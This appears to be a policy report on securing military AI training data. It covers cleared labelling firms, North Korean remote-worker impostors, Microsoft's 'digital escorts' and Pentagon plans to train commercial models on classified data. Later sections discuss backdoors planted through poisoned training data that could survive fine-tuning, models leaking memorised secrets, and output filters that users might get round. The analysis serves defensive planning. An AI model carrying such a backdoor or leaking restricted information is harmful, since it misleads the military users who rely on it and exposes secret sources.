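| Insider-threat programme | Required | Staff training on warning signs | Employer's choice |

Different columns of the table can apply to the same labeller in the same week. Enabled Intelligence gives all the work some protection by requiring its annotators to be citizens, pass a background check and work in the office. These are terms of employment, so another supplier could drop them for unclassified images unless the contract required them.

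### Scale AI's cleared labellers

Scale AI, which lost the Sequoia contract, advertises "cleared human labelers" and a Top Secret facility clearance in *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*. Its product page *Public Sector Data Engine*, however, mentions clearances only for the experts who check quality and plan the labelling.

The company's St. Louis centre probably explains the difference. In an account of the centre's first three years, Scale AI wrote that it gave work to hundreds of labelling specialists, many of them former baristas, artists and nurses, and that "more than one hundred team members" had obtained clearances. Much of the workforce may therefore have labelled unclassified images without a clearance. The centre has produced 100 million geospatial labels for the Pentagon, according to Scale AI's *Scale STL*.

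Scale's commercial business has relied on a far larger crowd of remote contractors, but the company appears to keep its defence labelling apart from them. The St. Louis centre has its own premises, and one Scale AI job advertisement refers to an "in-house expert data workforce" for public-sector customers. Another, *Subcontracts Manager, Public Sector*, is for someone to pass security and access requirements on to subcontractors. Scale has not published a description of where the separation begins, for instance whether uncleared defence work uses the same software and managers as commercial projects.

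The question matters because Scale has been careless with commercial data. In 2025 it left confidential files from Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relayed an investigation by Business Insider. Anyone with the link could edit some of the files, and some listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "cheating". Scale said it was investigating. No military data appears in the published accounts, and classified networks would not allow such sharing. Unclassified defence images would be better protected than the commercial files only if Scale's defence teams followed stricter rules.

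Defence has also been the smaller part of Scale's business. Jeans and Cai reported in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok* that Scale's annualised revenue was $750 million by late 2023, while its public government contracts had brought in $90 million since 2020. Most of its federal revenue came from a Maven labelling contract, which military officials had encouraged it to apply for. The imbalance may have eased since May 2026, when the Pentagon awarded Scale $500 million for help with sifting data and making decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

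### Waiting times and faster clearances

In late 2024, a new Top Secret clearance typically took roughly eight months, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Enabled Intelligence doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. New employees without a clearance would have had to start on unclassified images or with an interim clearance, which the government can grant after preliminary checks.

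The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is using AI to shorten background checks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who wants software to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a human. The headline therefore probably refers to particular steps, not the whole wait for a clearance. The software could make those steps less reliable if it marked a troubling file as routine and no one looked at it closely.

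For companies, sponsorship is often the harder obstacle. A startup needs a clearance to learn what the military wants, but usually can't get a sponsor until someone wants to give it classified work. Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, reported on 10 September that the Defense Innovation Unit, which released the xView dataset under its former name, DIUx, plans to sponsor startups itself. A company in a chosen field would submit information such as a product roadmap and might receive a small prototype contract. If DCSA approved the company, the unit would hold its facility clearance, probably for more than a year.

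Blake Moore, DCSA's chief operating officer, said the agency had already made facility clearances for such companies five to six times faster, but did not give the times in days. Much of the gain comes from handling requirements for staff and premises at the same time, which should not weaken the checks. The scheme could help a specialist labelling firm bid for work like Sequoia, though its labellers would still need their own clearances.

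The labellers would also need somewhere to do classified work. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile rooms for this purpose, for defence suppliers to share. Burkhart and colleagues note that these could save companies with a non-possessing clearance the expense of building their own. About 50 rooms for the whole country would suit engineers who need occasional access better than a hundred labellers who need a desk every day.

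### Price, scale and scarce skills

Wages are not the main obstacle to using American labellers. At $20 an hour, someone who labels 400 objects in an eight-hour day costs 40 cents per object, or $400,000 for a million objects. The Venezuelan worker in Medellín earned at most 25 cents a task. Tasks vary too much for an exact comparison, but a programme that spends hundreds of millions of dollars can afford the difference for its sensitive images.

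Requiring a clearance raises the price of labelling. In an older advertisement, *Data Labeling Quality Specialist, Public Sector*, Scale AI offered $17.25 an hour, or $24 to applicants who already had an active clearance, 39 per cent more. The customer also pays for secure rooms, experienced reviewers and the months in which new staff can't do the work they were hired for.

A security-cleared workforce is harder to expand than a crowd platform. Appen claims to have a million workers, while Enabled Intelligence had about 130 employees in late 2025, after it had won Sequoia and begun hiring for it. If a war required new labels for thousands of unfamiliar vehicles, a crowd platform could add people within days, but a cleared supplier would have to compete for people who already had clearances. Reviewers are even scarcer, because most experienced imagery analysts learned the work in the armed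 forces or an intelligence agency.

Language work is probably the hardest to staff with cleared people. Appen had to recruit Somali speakers in Kenya, and few of them could have qualified for an American clearance, which normally requires citizenship. Somali Americans can apply, but those who speak the language best often have close relatives in Somalia or Kenya. The guideline on foreign influence requires an adjudicator to consider whether someone could put pressure on them through those relatives. The government does clear such people, but each case may take longer, and some good transcribers will fail or not bother to apply. For public broadcasts in a rare language, a customer may reasonably prefer to use uncleared speakers and have a few cleared linguists check samples of their work.

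### A cleared insider: Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. In 2022 he began sharing classified intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat platform Discord. He first typed out what he had read and later posted photographs of printed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and in November 2024 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

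He was an airman, not a contractor, but his position resembled that of a junior employee at a cleared labelling company. His identity and clearance were genuine. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, a motive that an investigator looking for debts or foreign contacts would not easily find. His job was to keep the computers running, but he could also read intelligence that he did not need.

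According to the Air Force inspector general's report of December 2023, supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and later told him to stop looking into matters outside his job. He was seen doing it again in January 2023. Some members of the unit kept details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. An insider-threat programme depends on people reporting what they see their colleagues do, and a company with a deadline and a shortage of cleared staff might be just as reluctant to report it.

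A labeller could be harder to catch than Teixeira was. Anyone watching Teixeira could see that he was reading material unrelated to his work, whereas a labeller's job requires opening sensitive images all day. Strict limits on phones and printing would make it difficult to take the images out, but would not prevent false labels. Continuous vetting might reveal an arrest or heavy debt, but someone else would have to check the same images to discover that the labeller had started marking launchers as lorries.

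## Workers under false identities and foreign engineers under escort

Jack Teixeira had been vetted himself, but in two other cases someone other than the vetted person did the work. Someone in a scheme to earn money for North Korea used a stolen American identity to become a software engineer at a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and downloaded files on military technology. For nearly a decade, Microsoft's engineers in China maintained Pentagon cloud systems by dictating commands to security-cleared Americans, who often couldn't tell what the commands would do.

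### Three false engineers at a California contractor

Sanctions largely cut North Korea off from foreign banks and customers, so it sends IT workers abroad to take remote jobs under false names. California Insider cites a United Nations estimate of about 3,000 such workers overseas and another 1,000 inside the country. In June 2025 the Justice Department (2025) charged nine people over one of these schemes, which ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. It earned at least $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, computer repairs and other losses.

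To choose whom to impersonate, the group opened accounts with two online background-check services and used one of them to look up more than 700 Americans. It then used the identities of at least 39 of them in the fraud. It forged driving licences and Social Security cards that combined the American's details with the overseas worker's photograph, so an employer who checked them would find that the details belonged to a real person and the photograph matched the face on a video call. According to *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, the Justice Department's charging document against the scheme's manager in the United States, the group looked for vacancies at cleared defence contractors, among other employers.

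One such employer, which the court documents do not name, was a California contractor that develops "artificial intelligence-powered equipment and technologies". It received two false applications on 7 December 2023 and a third in January, and hired all three applicants as full-time software engineers. Each submitted a signed federal form declaring that he was an American citizen.

| Name used | Claimed home | Where the laptop went | Hired | Wages paid |
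|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan Duc N. | California | New Jersey | 9 January 2024 | $33,757 |
| William D. | Georgia | New York | 25 January 2024 | $26,278 |
| Christopher M. | Georgia, with a California licence | California | 21 February 2024 | $17,038 |

None of the laptops went to the state where its user claimed to live. A clerk who compared the delivery addresses with the applications could have asked why, although remote workers do move or have parcels sent to relatives. Calling a previous employer might have made a false identity more convincing. Someone using the name Lan Duc N. had been paid by a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts until two weeks before the application, and that company might have confirmed the employment.

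### The American helpers

The overseas workers needed people in the United States to receive their laptops. When a laptop arrived, a helper logged in with the worker's password and installed remote desktop software so that the worker could use it from abroad. Some helpers instead attached a KVM switch, a device that relays the laptop's screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. Either way, the employer saw a company laptop connecting from an American home. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm. According to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025), the FBI raided 21 suspected laptop farms in one week that June.

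Kejia Wang, an American citizen in New Jersey, supervised at least five helpers. One of them, Zhenxing Wang, installed two remote desktop programs on Lan Duc N.'s laptop on 19 January 2024. For the laptop for Christopher M., Kejia Wang told a helper in California not to install any remote access software at first. Three weeks later, he told the helper to attach a particular KVM switch. He may have wanted to avoid a program that the contractor's security staff could detect. The helper added remote access software at the end of March, a few days before the contractor dismissed the false employee.

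The helper in New York received $36,456 over a year for this simple work, in transfers with notes such as "NY November Laptops". Another helper, in California, was on active duty in the US armed forces and held a Secret clearance. The indictment doesn't link this person to the contractor's laptops, but it shows that a government investigation had cleared someone who was willing to let strangers into American companies for a fee.

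### The stolen files and the prosecutions

Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas used Lan Duc N.'s laptop to download files from the contractor's servers. Some were marked under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict the export of American military technology. The indictment describes them only as "technical data and other information", so the public does not know which equipment they concerned. Under ITAR, technical data is information needed to design, build, operate or repair military equipment, such as drawings and manuals.

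Neither the indictment nor the department's announcements mention training data. The news site SOFX reported that the North Koreans took "artificial intelligence data", but the site seems to have confused the contractor's business with the contents of the stolen files. Images for training a military model could count as technical data, so the stolen files may have included some, but there is no evidence that they did.

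The indictment has five conspiracy counts: wire and mail fraud, money laundering, identity theft, damage to protected computers and violation of the sanctions on North Korea. None is for espionage or violating arms-export rules. The Justice Department charged Kejia Wang separately. He pleaded guilty in September 2025, and Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty in January 2026. In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92, and ordered them to forfeit a combined $600,000, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The other eight defendants were still at large, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the financing of such schemes. Nobody has been convicted of taking the files, and the court documents do not identify the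 person who downloaded them.

The contractor spent $106,200 on repairs, legal fees and other costs, more than it had paid the three in wages. The indictment does not explain how the contractor discovered the fraud. The contractor dismissed Christopher M. on 3 April, and payments to all three stopped at about the same time, so it may have discovered all three at once.

### What an impostor could do to a model

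An engineer working under a false identity could do more harm in an AI company than a labeller doing the same. The person using Lan Duc N.'s laptop had access for just over 50 working days. In that time, a labeller entering five false labels a day would enter about 250. An engineer could change that many in a few minutes with a short program.

These workers had a reason not to damage the product, because doing so would put their salaries at risk. In a separate case in Georgia, however, the Justice Department alleges that a North Korean working remotely under a stolen identity altered the source code of two of his employer's smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer virtual currency, and took about $740,000. The alleged aim was money, but the same access would let someone alter a training dataset if a government asked.

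Labelling platforms may be easier to enter than this contractor was. The contractor asked for a licence, a Social Security card and a citizenship declaration, and sent out its own computers. An impostor would have less to forge on a platform that requires only an accuracy test and a payment account, and he would use his own machine, so nobody would need to run a laptop farm. He would see much less than an engineer does, but one group could hold dozens of accounts. If the platform checked labels by having different people label the same image, several of them might belong to that group.

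### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft presumably knew the identities of the engineers it employed in China. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed in July 2025 that these engineers helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon allows only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle its most sensitive unclassified data, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to enter the engineers' commands.

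When a cloud product needed maintenance, an engineer in China typically filed a ticket to take on the work, an escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer sent commands, sometimes after briefly describing the task, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and the escort pasted the commands into the federal cloud. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these sessions a month.

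Insight Global advertised the escort job in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour, less than Enabled Intelligence offers its labellers. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred". An escort who worked there said that people got the job because of their clearances, and that the tasks varied too widely for anyone to learn what to look for. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, wrote that if someone ran a harmful script named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea".

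Escorting began as a rule for repairs in restricted government offices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended that maintenance workers without the right clearance or citizenship have an escort who was cleared and "technically qualified". An escort can stop a visitor from opening the wrong cabinet by watching him, but in cloud work the danger is in the engineer's instructions, and an escort who doesn't understand them provides very little protection.

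Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, told ProPublica that officials had suggested hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud. Microsoft considered this too expensive on a large scale, and Crowley called the escorts "the path of least resistance". He also argued that the government already bought software from companies that couldn't say who had written all of it. This is a reasonable point, and it applies equally to the base models the Pentagon now buys from AI companies. But finished software can be tested before it is installed, whereas the escorts entered commands directly into systems already in use.

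### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft said its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts were trained to protect both. An employee in the United States reviewed requests for safety through a process called Lockbox, and automated checks scanned code for vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who says he helped develop the arrangement, pointed to audit logs, which record system activity, and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson said an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that he saw no extra threat from employees in other countries.

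These safeguards probably made an attack harder, but Microsoft gave ProPublica few details of Lockbox, so outsiders cannot judge whether its reviewers understood the commands any better than the escorts did. Logs help only if somebody competent reads them, and they may reveal an intrusion only after the data has been taken. The engineers had no direct access, but an engineer still decides what the system does if the escort pastes in a command he doesn't understand.

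Erickson also overlooks the law that foreign employees live under. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security forces. An honest engineer with a good record could therefore become a threat without changing his views or employer, and Microsoft might never find out.

ProPublica found no proof that any of these engineers attacked the government, and it is difficult to know whether one did. ProPublica also did not report that they had handled a military model or its training data.

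Several people had warned Microsoft about the skills gap, and in 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress. The inspector general of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and referred it to the agency's management. When ProPublica asked about escorts a year later, the agency's spokesman at first could not find anyone who had heard of them.

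Microsoft says it described the escorts in its applications for government approval. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Pentagon, and the plan did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft may have disclosed that it used escorts but not whom they were escorting.

### The Pentagon's response and the law

Within days of the first article, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. That summer he opened an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme. In December 2025, the Pentagon did not tell ProPublica how far either had got.

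New rules for cloud suppliers in September 2025 were less strict than Hegseth's statement. According to ProPublica, they allow foreign staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the systems, but escorts must now be technically qualified in the specific code or technology. Suppliers must also log the identities of the escort and the escorted worker, the worker's country of origin, the commands executed and the settings changed.

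Requiring qualified escorts addresses the skills gap, but it could remove most of the savings. Someone who can judge every command in a complicated cloud service could probably do the maintenance alone, and would expect more than $18 an hour. Suppliers will be tempted to define "qualified" loosely, so the Pentagon would need to test some escorts itself to check their skills. With the new logs, investigators will no longer have to reconstruct who was on the other end of a call.

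In December 2025 Congress barred people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems, even under American supervision. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) identifies the ban as Section 1692 of the annual defence policy law. The section also requires the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts. ProPublica reports that the defence secretary had to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years.

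Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. GovWin describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations, and ProPublica also refers to people based there. An earlier House version used citizenship, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA*, so GovWin's later summary may reflect that draft. The law would bar a Chinese citizen working in Seattle if it goes by citizenship, and an Indian citizen working in Shanghai if it goes by location.

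### Cloud maintenance and training data

A company that trains a model in the cloud relies on the cloud supplier's staff to keep the machines running, and those staff can learn something about the project without opening the training images. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), proposed by a Republican member of the House, covered information about a system, including access logs and data schemas, as well as the data in it. A schema describes how data is organised and, for a labelled dataset, might contain the class list. The logs could show which images the engineers opened most often before an operation.

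Tampering through maintenance would require a command that changes the files. Suppose an engineer sends a script described as deleting duplicate images, but it also deletes every picture of a launcher in snow. A cleared escort with no experience of machine learning would take this for a routine clean-up. The developers might later blame the model's mistakes on a shortage of examples.

The ban applies to the Pentagon's cloud systems, so it may not cover a military model that a supplier trains in its own commercial account before delivering it. ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used similar escorts in a cloud service for other government agencies. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record about whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not reply.

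### Identity proofing

Identity proofing establishes that a claimed person exists and that the applicant is that person. An employer collects documents, confirms that they are genuine and match official records, and then compares the applicant with them. The California contractor's impostors used real Americans' details with photographs of themselves. A check with the agency that issued the licence could have exposed the forgery if it had returned the original photograph, which would have shown someone else.

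Overseas workers would also have found it difficult to meet a requirement to appear in person. But the group already had paid helpers in several states, and one of them could have gone to the office with a forged licence showing the helper's own face. An employer therefore has to check periodically that the person doing the work is the one who came in. It could compare faces on unannounced video calls or have staff work on site for part of the week. If the three handled only unclassified files, including ITAR-controlled ones, they would not generally have needed a clearance.

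An identity check at registration is not enough for remote labellers, because they can share or rent out their accounts. Repeated face scans would make this harder, but they require the platform to store biometric data on thousands of poorly paid people, many of whom label only non-sensitive material, such as shop fronts. Reserving the scans for military tasks would be more proportionate. Enabled Intelligence avoids much of the problem by having its labellers work in an office.

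Better identity checks would have made no difference at Microsoft, whose engineers were not pretending to be anyone else.

### Device control

Device control means the employer decides which computers may connect, what runs on them and where they are. The contractor could have blocked employees from installing software, which would have kept the two remote desktop programs off Lan Duc N.'s laptop. It could also have asked him to collect the machine in person. Checking the laptop's location would have been less useful, since it really was in New Jersey.

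A KVM switch is harder to detect because the laptop may treat it as an ordinary screen and keyboard. Some security software can recognise common models, but a careful helper could disguise one. The device also gets round any block on downloads, because whatever appears on the screen in New Jersey also appears overseas.

The contractor could have limited the damage by restricting what each laptop could reach. Lan Duc N. was downloading files, some of them export-controlled, within weeks of being hired. If new engineers could have opened only the files their current task required, an impostor would have had less to steal, and repeated attempts to open other folders would have given him away. Microsoft had already applied this kind of control, because its foreign engineers could not connect to the Pentagon's systems themselves. The risk there was in what the escorts typed.

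### Skilled supervision

Microsoft lacked skilled supervision, in which someone who understands the work examines it before it takes effect. A supplier could have assigned specialists to particular products, tested unfamiliar scripts on a copy of the system, or limited engineers to commands that a qualified American had already approved. Pre-approved commands would suit routine jobs but not emergencies, when engineers often have to improvise.

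The same review would have helped the California contractor less, because the three impostors did real software work to keep drawing their salaries, and a manager who reviewed their code might have found nothing wrong. Review would have been more useful against an impostor who tried to change the product. In a training project, a second engineer would read every script that adds, deletes or relabels data, and the company would keep an untouched copy of the dataset for comparison. The company would need to confirm the second engineer's identity separately, because this contractor had hired three impostors in six weeks, and two of them could have approved each other's changes.

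## Training commercial models on classified data in government-controlled facilities

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in a government data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

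Contractors have built military models on classified networks before, including some of Maven's. But those models detect objects and return only boxes and class names, while a language model writes sentences that can repeat what it learned from a secret report. The Decoder describes the plan as the first known sign that makers of language models, such as OpenAI or xAI, could train them directly on classified data, which might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon intends to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

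No official or company appears to have announced that the classified training has begun, or which companies will take part.

### What the agreements cover

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers the deployment of their technology for "lawful operational use" and does not mention training. The companies are allowed to work on networks that hold secret data and on the most classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some were still settling contract details on the day of the announcement.

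The contracts are mostly secret. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to the defence secretary in July that Congress had received no details of them except that they permit lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, but none of her questions were about training.

Earlier contracts could allow companies to train commercial models on classified data. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI document lists the "refinement" of special "Mission Models"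 for national security among the things the company must deliver. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this document was a draft. The February 2026 contract for classified networks has the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text below it. Refinement could mean further training, or only changes to a model's instructions and safeguards.

### Reading a document and learning from it

Commercial models can already use classified documents without being trained on them. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks about a foreign missile brigade, for example, search software finds relevant reports that the analyst has permission to open and passes their text to the model with the question. The model writes an answer without changing its parameters. If the government later withdraws a report, or the analyst's permission to read it, the next answer will not draw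 on it.

In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, chief executive of the software company Unstructured, says retrieval preserves strict access controls because analysts can retrieve only what their job requires. His company gains if agencies choose retrieval, but his argument is sound as long as the permissions are set correctly.

Training on a report changes the model's parameters, spreading the report's information across billions of numbers that also store everything else the model has learned. An administrator can restrict access to a file but not to a single fact inside a model, and deleting the original report does not change the model. The dependable way to remove the information is to return to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it without the report, which is expensive if done often.

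Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, particularly passages that appear many times. Intelligence archives contain a lot of repetition because analysts copy striking sentences from reports into summaries and then into briefings. A model may therefore be most likely to memorise the sentences that analysts considered most important.

The Pentagon has a reason to accept some of this risk. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* points out that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers, for example about a situation that resembles a past event the public never heard of. Retrieval gives a model only a few documents at a time, which may not be enough to teach it an unfamiliar skill such as interpreting radar signals. The News International reports that Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and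 International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sees a Catch-22, since too much data endangers secrecy and too little makes the tool less useful.

### One model for people with different clearances

Keeping the model in a secure building protects fairly well against outsiders, but Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, is among those who worry about a leak inside the government. A trained model could repeat information from a restricted source to someone who is cleared to use the facility but not to see that source.

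Suppose an intelligence agency has tapped a foreign general's telephone and restricts the transcripts to a small approved group. The model trains on the transcripts along with thousands of less sensitive reports. A logistics officer who has a Top Secret clearance but is outside that group then asks when the general's brigade will move, and the model gives a date that the general mentioned only on that telephone. The answer carries no marking, so the officer may put the date in an ordinary planning document. If the general learns that his enemy knew the date, he may change telephones.

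Such a leak would be hard to investigate. Language models also invent plausible details, so a security officer would first have to find out whether the date was real, and asking people about it could spread the secret further. If the software had retrieved the date from a report, a log could show which reports it had opened, but no such record exists when a model answers from what it learned in training.

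A malicious user could search a shared model for secrets by asking hundreds of slightly different questions, all of which might look like ordinary work. Jack Teixeira's supervisors noticed his interest in intelligence outside his job, but they might not notice someone in his position using a model this way.

The Pentagon could train a separate model for each compartment, the group of people approved for a particular source. The logistics officer's model would then not be trained on the transcripts. But many analysts need to combine sources, and even ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of access, too many to train and test a model for each. It would be cheaper to train a small add-on for each compartment and load only the add-ons that a user is entitled to, but testers would still have difficulty checking how all the combinations behave.

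Changing suppliers would add to the cost. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants several companies' models on classified networks because the leading one may change every month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An archive of documents works with any new model, but training has to be repeated for each one. With three suppliers and ten compartments, the Pentagon would need 30 rounds of training, and 30 more whenever all three suppliers released a better model. If it didn't retrain, it would be tied to the models it had already trained. Michael said in September that the move away from Anthropic's models, which followed a contract dispute, was about 90 per cent complete. It would presumably have taken longer if the Pentagon had trained those models on classified data.

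A simpler rule would admit only people cleared for everything in the training set. This is the safest of these options, but the most restricted document would determine who could use the whole model. Adding a sensitive source to improve the model's answers would also reduce the number of people allowed to read them. The rule might suit a small team working on one country's missiles, but it would conflict with the Pentagon's wish to give AI to as many people as possible.

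Output checks would let more people use the same model. Software or a human reviewer would examine each answer and withhold anything the user should not see. The checker would need access to secrets to recognise them, so the checking system would itself become a collection of secrets. It would also have to catch paraphrases, because the model might omit a general's name but still describe "a senior officer's plans" in enough detail to reveal the source. A cautious filter would block many harmless answers, and users under pressure would look for ways round it.

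These checks also depend on accurate markings. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). The memo behind it attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures. Software might mark old documents faster than people can, which would help sort them before training. But if it put a restricted report in the wrong group, the model would learn from the report, and an output check that relied on the same marking would let through answers based on it.

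The planned trial with unclassified data could measure how much of its training data a model might leak. Testers could insert invented facts into the training set, some once and others 50 times, then try to make the finished model reveal them. Measuring only accuracy would show whether the training was useful, but not how serious the leakage might be.

### Who would still have access

Cleared staff would have to prepare the data before training. They would choose the reports, remove duplicates, convert old formats and probably write sample questions with good answers. They would need to read across many sources, which would give them a wider view than most analysts have. They could also add false material, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples might be enough for a simple backdoor. A second person would therefore have to check their work, despite their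 clearances.

The companies that run the data centres are another possible source of risk. Amazon Web Services, for instance, offers secure cloud infrastructure that lets defence agencies use AI on classified networks, according to The News International. A data centre's administrators could be a risk even if they never read the training data, because the finished model is itself valuable. The training archive may need a building full of storage, but a model trained on it would probably fit on a few portable drives. A thief could then question a copy for as long as they liked, with no checks on its output.

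Company engineers may need to see the data in more than "rare cases." When training goes wrong, engineers usually look at the examples that caused the trouble, and few government employees have experience with models of this size. The Pentagon could ask the companies to write the training software outside and let cleared government staff run it, but every unexplained failure would then take longer to fix. Companies can also learn about military interests without seeing the training data. The Intercept reports that the 2025 contracts allow them to receive test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. The February 2026 amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside military staff in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations.

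Ownership of the trained copy is also in question, because it would contain both the Pentagon's secrets and the company's most valuable trade secret, the parameters of its base model. Neither side could safely give the other unrestricted control of it. The Pentagon owns the data, but that does not determine who may inspect the copy, repair it or decide when to destroy it.

A secure facility does not protect against earlier tampering with the base model. The crowd workers, website owners and data companies that contributed to that model would have no access to the classified data, but a backdoor planted through their contributions might survive the additional training. A closed network would make it hard for a backdoored model to send secrets out, but would not stop it from giving false answers.

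The Pentagon can examine some base models more freely than others. Breaking Defense reports that Michael told CNBC the May agreements include open-source suppliers. If a company publishes a model's parameters, government staff can test and train the model without the company's engineers, although an adversary can study the same parameters. Reflection is harder to assess. Warren noted in July that the company had not yet publicly released a model, so independent researchers had not been able to look for weaknesses.

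### Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine already runs a controlled environment, the Brave1 Dataroom, where companies train models on military data. Brave1, a government-backed group that supports defence technology firms, created it with the American company Palantir, according to Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). The defence and digital ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute also take part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom's first aim is to help interceptor drones recognise and stop Russian drones.

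Developers work with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather conditions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom by June 2026. It is open to Ukrainian defence developers, but accounts of the admission checks differ. Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models* refers to "security clearance procedures", and Militarnyi's *Ukraine, Together With Palantir, Launches AI Platform for Drone Interception Development* to "compliance procedures". The difference may come from translation, but a compliance check might examine only the company, while a clearance would also cover its engineers.

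Ukraine can give more people access to its images of Russian drones than the Pentagon could give to an archive of intelligence reports, because Russia knows what its own drones look like and would learn little about them from a leaked picture. Russian engineers might still learn from the images how far Ukrainian cameras can see and what weather obscures their view. A model trained to find drones is also unlikely to reveal secrets from another source, since it does not generate text. Tampering may be the greater concern, because dozens of companies could train models on the same altered dataset. However, with so many developers using the images, someone is more likely to notice a wrong label.

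It is unclear whether companies may take the images out of the Dataroom. The trained models have to leave it because they are meant for drones, and some of those drones will crash where Russian troops can recover them. Unless the developers have protected the software on board, Russian engineers could run it and look for a paint scheme or flight path that it fails to recognise. Ukraine may also later share algorithms with its allies through the Dataroom, according to Digital State.

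## Foreign staff at AI laboratories: the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic and the vetting proposals

A secure data centre can limit who handles classified training data, but the company's ordinary staff have already built the commercial model brought into the centre. At the leading American AI laboratories, many of these staff come from abroad. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a federal court that foreign staff added to the risk of relying on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though the dispute before the court had begun over a different issue.

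### The supply-chain-risk designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

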